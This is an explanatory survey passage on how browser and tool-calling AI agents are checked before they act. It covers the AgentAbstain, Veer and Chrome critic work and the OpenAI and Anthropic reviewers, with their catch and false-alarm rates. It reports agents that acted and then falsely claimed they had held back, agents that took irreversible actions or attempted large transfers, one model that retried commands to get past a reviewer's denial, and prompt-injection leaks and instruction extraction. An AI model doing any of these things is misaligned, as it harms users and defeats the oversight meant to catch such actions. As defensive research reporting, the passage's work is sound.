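Sometimes the decisive fact is on a page the agent has not opened, or on no page it can open. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied predictive guardrails) tested tool-calling agents on requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". In the difficult version, two reservations fit the name, and the researchers varied how much of this the search revealed. The action was irreversible, so an agent that could not tell which reservation the user meant should have asked.

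The experiment covered 36 earlier agents and three newer models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. The table shows how often the agents went ahead with an action.

| What the search returns | Earlier agents | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
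| The first of two, with a total of 2 | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Most earlier agents could report the total when asked about it separately, but many still acted on the visible record. The earlier agents that opened the second record rarely acted, while about three quarters of the others did. The newer models always opened the second record when the search gave a total, but when the search gave no sign of another match, they were at least as likely to act as the earlier agents.

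A better critic can't solve that last case by itself. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same with one matching record as with two, the agent will act without first asking a question equally often in both cases. Adding a check doesn't help, because it lowers both rates by the same amount. The same limit applies to a critic that reads only the same search results. It could refer every cancellation to the user but could not pick out the ambiguous ones.

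A user's statements can help or mislead an agent. When a user asked for a folder or similar record to be deleted and a search showed that it still contained an item, earlier agents went ahead in 67% of runs. The rate fell to 28% if the user had also said the record was empty, perhaps because the agents noticed the contradiction. But when the user wrongly said that only one reservation matched, agents acted 78% of the time instead of 65%.

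An agent can reasonably act first if the user can still reverse the action and the agent mentions the doubt, because an undo option is of little use to someone who doesn't know that anything went wrong. In one test, 13 earlier agents had a tool to restore what they had cancelled. Twelve of them acted even though there were two matches, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

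The researchers then added a second customer with the same name and postcode to τ-bench's shop. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Showing both customers reduced these mistakes but revealed one customer's details to the other. The best solution was to make the search require the user's street before returning an account. No agent then changed the wrong account, and the agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% with only one such customer. This works only if the user knows the street and gives it truthfully.

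On a shop's website, the equivalent problem might be an order page that shows the most recent lamp order and puts an earlier one behind a small "View all" link. A critic could have the agent open that link before cancelling anything. If the page has no such link, only the user can say which lamp they meant.

### Refusals that come after the action

A critic would matter less if agents reliably stopped themselves. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 263 pairs of tasks for tool-calling agents. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task is almost identical, but a missing detail, a broken tool or a contradiction means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

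The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got almost as many. On average, the models passed 81% of the tasks that called for action but only 59% of those that called for restraint. They were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. The models predate mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent carried out the critical action and then claimed to have held back. Most of these cases came from tasks that involved changing data, where they made up about 4% of runs. GPT-5.1 did this in 10% of such runs. The user then has to deal with the damage after being falsely told that the agent didn't take the action.

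Agents can also discover a problem too late. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out. A critic that checked the cancellation against the whole request could have prevented this. In the lamp example, before letting the agent cancel the old order, it would check whether the shop could deliver a new lamp to the office.

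In 74% of the failures that arose partway through a task, a tool had already returned the warning sign and the agent continued anyway, so more information would not have prevented most of these failures. In another case, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

### Correct clicks with unwanted results

Some pages are designed to mislead the agent. In Yang and colleagues' example, a page automatically adds a warranty to the purchase. An ordinary critic has no good verdict, because approving the checkout buys the warranty and blocking it prevents the purchase. Their proposed system, Veer, removes the warranty and then lets the agent check out.

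Veer works in several steps:

1. It lists what the user's instruction authorises. Nothing on a web page can add to this list.
2. Before each action, it predicts what the action would commit the user to, including options that the site selected on earlier pages.
3. If the action would commit the user to something unauthorised, Veer identifies the setting responsible, decides what it should be and notes which progress to preserve.
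4. It plans all the necessary corrections before changing anything.
5. It makes the corrections one at a time and checks the page after each. If the page changes in an unexpected way, it makes a new plan.
6. It returns control to the agent, which continues the task.

If Veer is still unsure after looking for more evidence, it does not release the action. In one test, a user wanted to know the date of a flu shot, and the agent was about to consent to broad sharing of health data. Veer cleared the consent, and the agent then found the date.

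The researchers tested Veer on two sets of tasks with deceptive pages, mainly with GPT-5.6-Luna. Each cell shows the share of runs in which a deception succeeded, then the share in which the agent finished the task without falling for one.

| Test | No defence | SafePred | Veer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena, one deception (88 runs) | 29.5% / 60.2% | 28.4% / 63.6% | 4.5% / 85.2% |
| TrickyArena, several deceptions (68 runs) | 54.4% / 38.2% | 55.9% / 36.8% | 14.7% / 67.6% |
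| WebDecept (315 runs) | 37.5% / 28.6% | 38.1% / 38.7% | 0.3% / 41.0% |

SafePred helped the agent finish more tasks but hardly reduced how often it was deceived. The case most like the warranty was a donation that a shop had added to the basket. Agents fell for it in 37 of 45 runs without a defence, in 39 with SafePred, and in none with Veer.

On WebDecept, Veer produced only seven more safe completions than SafePred, a difference that could be due to chance. Its main benefit there was preventing harm, with one successful deception instead of 120. Two of the seven WebDecept scenarios, including one in which the price changes in the basket, have no defined safe way to finish, so stopping there is not necessarily a mistake.

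In the 88 runs with one deception, task success fell from 86.4% to 51.1% when Veer only blocked bad actions instead of correcting the page. Safe completions fell from 75 to 44, and 10 deceptions got through instead of 4. In this experiment, much of the loss in task success that guardrails usually cause came from how the guardrail responded to a problem it had recognised.

An attacker can also write text on a page to mislead the critic itself. Chrome reduces this risk by hiding the page's raw content from its critic.

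Veer's corrections carry their own risks, because each one is another action on the user's account. Veer might remove a warranty that the user wanted but didn't mention. It can also correct a problem only if there is visible evidence of it and a control that can fix it. For example, it can untick a box, but it can't correct a fee that a shop's server adds after checkout without showing it anywhere.

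## Evidence from deployed browser agents

By late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offered browser agents with some check on actions before the browser executed them. In Google's Chrome, a separate critic reviews every action. OpenAI has mainly relied on training the agent itself to stop and ask the user. Anthropic lets users either approve actions themselves or leave the decision to a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe.

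### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the critic Google announced in December 2025. A planning model reads the page and chooses the next action, then the critic, a second model built with Gemini, approves or rejects it. The critic reviews every proposed action, so adding a lamp to the basket gets the same check as paying for it.

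The critic's main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an advertisement or a customer review to take control of the agent. The planning model has to read such text to do its work, but the critic sees only metadata about the action. Parker accepts this loss of context because the critic only has to approve or reject the action. If the critic rejects it, the planning model tries again.

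The critic judges whether an action serves the user's goal, not whether the user could undo it, so it should approve "Place order" if the user asked for a lamp on final sale. Chrome handles irreversible actions through separate confirmations. The agent must ask the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. It also "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. Chrome checks sites against a fixed list of sensitive ones, so it can't miss a bank on that list. Recognising a consequential action is harder, and a model can get it wrong.

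A variant of the critic also checks each new site before the agent opens it. This limits which sites a hijacked agent can reach, but it would not stop an agent from cancelling the lamp order, since "Edit address" and "Cancel order" are on the same site.

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the critic as part of auto browse, the Chrome feature that carries out tasks for the user. It says Chrome requires human approval before the agent finalises a contract, submits a financial transaction or sends a mass email. That is a firmer promise than Parker's, but neither source reports a catch rate, a false alarm rate or a count of vetoes. Google runs automated attacks against the agent and tracks how many succeed, so it has at least some of the relevant numbers.

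Kanchwala's *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* reports that the feature has expanded to paying subscribers in India, who can use it on desktop and Android. As a further control, Google has proposed restricted sessions in which agents need permission before they navigate, click or run scripts, according to Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026).

### OpenAI's confirmations

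OpenAI released Operator, its first browser agent, in January 2025. Operator had no separate critic for ordinary mistakes, so the actor had to recognise a risky step and ask the user about it. Willison (2025) credits the security researcher Johann Rehberger with obtaining a copy of Operator's instructions. The copy told Operator to ask before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, and not to ask before adding items to a cart. This distinction is similar to WebGuard's between HIGH and LOW actions.

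OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a test in which the agent ran without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected use and made 13 harmful or annoying mistakes. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder on the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. With only 100 prompts, the true rate of mistakes like these five could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

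OpenAI then tested the finished agent, Operator, on 607 tasks in 20 risky categories. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it. The system card doesn't report how often it asked unnecessarily, and an agent that asked before every click would have scored 100%. Operator also refused some tasks, including banking transactions, and paused on email sites when the user stopped watching.

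Later models have similar scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for general confirmations. The general score has stayed between 0.91 and 0.94 for seven models, starting with GPT-5.2. This card doesn't report a false alarm rate either.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more informative test, which measures outcomes. Models carry out computer and browser tasks in realistic workplace software, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items make mistakes easy. Every task has a safe solution. OpenAI ran each model with and without its confirmation policy, which is written instructions on when to get the user's approval. The table gives the rates of unwanted outcomes.

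| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions but only about a third of its unauthorised messages. Perhaps a payment page is easier to recognise as a place to stop than a message is. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so the choice of actor mattered more than the instructions. The card doesn't give the number of tasks, so we can't tell whether Astra's small improvement with the policy is real. It also doesn't report how often the agents interrupted the user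 or finished the work.

OpenAI also has a separate critic, Auto-review, which began as a check on coding agents. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, includes results for Auto-review on computer-use tasks chosen because they provoke misbehaviour. Auto-review lowered the rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol, a reduction of about 80%. For Astra, the rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8%, a reduction of only 25%, possibly because the mistakes that a careful actor still makes are harder to recognise. These results are the closest any of these companies has come to publishing a controlled test of a separate critic on screen actions, though OpenAI again omits the size of the test and the number of harmless actions blocked.

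A critic also has to keep blocking an action if the actor tries it again. In another test, OpenAI started each run just after Auto-review had denied an action. Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by submitting a similar command again, and Astra never tried to.

### Anthropic's permission modes

Anthropic launched its browser agent as a limited pilot in August 2025. BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* reports that the agent needed human confirmation before it published anything, made a purchase or shared personal data.

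Users of Claude in Chrome can now choose among three modes, according to Anthropic's guide to permissions. In manual mode, the agent asks the user before each action. In automatic mode, the system reviews each action, blocks those it finds unsafe and sometimes asks the user. In the third mode, nothing checks the actions.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that the automatic mode uses the same mechanism as "auto mode" in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A classifier checks actions, such as opening a new website or typing into a page, against the user's original request. Unlike Chrome's confirmations, this check can let a purchase that matches the request go ahead without asking the user, but the classifier then has to detect whether the basket contains the wrong item.

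The available tests of this mechanism in a browser concern attacks. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, some of them in tasks that used a browser. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models without auto mode, so the test could barely measure what the classifier adds. The test also used a browser connection built for it instead of Claude in Chrome. The figures for ordinary mistakes all come from coding.

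### How well the coding reviewers work

Coding reviewers judge shell commands, file deletions and uploads rather than browser clicks, and a model that recognises a dangerous command may still misread a shop's checkout page. These reviewers are relevant because they also judge actions before an agent takes them, and because outsiders have tested one of them.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) use a separate reviewer because developers optimise the main agent to finish tasks, so it may come to treat approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether an action should run. It takes into account what the user wanted and can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

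The table below shows the published results for Auto-review and for Claude Code's auto mode. "Overeager" actions go beyond what the user asked for. The early figures for auto mode are Anthropic's, as reported by the blog gu-log (2026). The independent test is *Measuring the Permission Gate*, and its figures are taken from besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The last row comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

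| Reviewer | Risky actions tested | Caught | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| Auto mode, early 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 83% | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Auto mode, early 2026 | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 94.3% | Same as above |
| Auto mode, independent test | 142 actions beyond a vague request | 19.0% | 19.8% of 111 actions |
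| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands | 89% | None given |

Anthropic's auto mode works in two stages. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of legitimate ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted. The 17% is based on 52 actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

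The independent test had a much worse result, partly because it was designed to be difficult. Its 128 prompts covered tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files, and many left the intended scope or the level of risk unclear. The result was also worse because 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, since auto mode did not send it every file edit. Of the 160 that did, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones. A language model assigned most of the labels, with some human checking, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Still, requests with unclear limits are common on the web, such as "cancel the lamp" from a user who may have ordered two.

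Auto-review checks only the actions that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tries to take outside its sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review checked the other 720 and denied 7. A browser critic can't skip actions this way, because every click on a real shop's site reaches the live page. If it had to review all 10,000 actions and wrongly blocked 0.9% of them, it would raise about 90 false alarms.

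### Do people read what they approve?

A confirmation protects users only if they notice the mistake. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who used a coding agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers, who did not know which of their behaviours the study measured, rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

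Testers stopped only 6 commands that auto mode had let through, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

These testers had less to lose than someone spending their own money, and many people will find a shell command harder to judge than a request to buy eggs for 31 dollars. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But its data from real use suggest a similar habit. Users approved 97% of permission requests. About half of active command-line users had standing rules approving certain shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off. Most of the approved requests were probably harmless, so the 97% alone does not prove carelessness.

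The result casts doubt on OpenAI's estimate that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time, so the estimate holds only if users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about. If users caught 13.6% of those mistakes, the reduction would be about 13%. Each question would also be worth much less under the pausing rule.

One remedy is to ask the user for approval less often. Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research prototype described earlier, does this by giving actions fixed labels, so a model judges only the actions that the labels leave open. Mozannar and colleagues published the labels and the model's instructions, so outsiders can see when the system should ask. But the labels settle only the easy cases, and the model may still ask too often about clicks.

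Another remedy is to show the user the predicted consequence of an action. Instead of asking "Click 'Cancel order'?", the agent could write, "This cancels your lamp order, and the shop has none left." Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests, so people evidently read some kinds of request more closely than others. This comparison does not test whether a predicted consequence helps, because users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they spotted a danger. A proper test would randomly show users either the plain question or the prediction, and would include some wrong predictions. A confident prediction such as "You can cancel this later" could make a careless user even less careful.

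### Two unwanted actions by Operator

In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that he had asked Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery, and that it bought a dozen for about $31 without asking him first. Operator's own purchase confirmation should have stopped this. A separate critic would also have found the error easy to catch, because the request was to find eggs and the action was to buy them. Even a critic that saw only metadata could have detected the difference. When an agent checks its own actions, the misunderstanding that leads it to buy the eggs can also lead it to skip the confirmation.

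The same month, Willison described an attack in which Operator opened a Hacker News account where the user was already logged in, copied the private email address and leaked it through a text box. This was a security researcher's demonstration, but the leak was as irreversible as a real one. Operator was supposed to ask before the final step, but a web page can send text to its server as the agent types, so the harm can be complete before the agent presses a "Submit" button. Chrome's check on new sites might have stopped the agent from opening Hacker News, if the site had nothing to do with the task. A check on text entry, like the one in Claude in Chrome, would have provided another chance to stop the leak before the agent typed the address.

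Comparable public accounts from 2026 are harder to find for browser agents. Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices, but all involved its coding agent, and all ended well. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

### What product figures leave out

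Companies choose which cases and figures to publish. Anthropic's three cases are all actions its classifier stopped, and a company has little reason to collect the ones that got through. Google publishes the design of its critic without any results. OpenAI reports how often its models request confirmation, but not how often those requests are unnecessary. The missing numbers aren't necessarily bad, but without them readers can't tell how a product balances missed harm against needless interruptions.

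The number of blocked actions doesn't show how much harm was prevented. Gusto, a payroll company and Anthropic customer, saw a denial in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but most of those denials could be false alarms. Checking this would require examining the denied actions.

Missed mistakes are harder to count. If an agent orders the wrong lamp and the user sends it back, the company may never hear of it. If the agent changes a privacy setting, the user may not notice for years. A confirmed purchase looks the same in the company's records whether the user checked the basket or clicked "Yes" out of habit.

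Anthropic examined real sessions for unintended harm, but only those its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Neither figure includes harm that the safety systems missed.

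A company could estimate how many harmful actions its critic misses by having people review a random sample of approved actions and their outcomes. The sample would have to be large. If reviewers checked 300 approved actions and found no harm, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of all approved actions were harmful. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could still take nearly 100 harmful ones.
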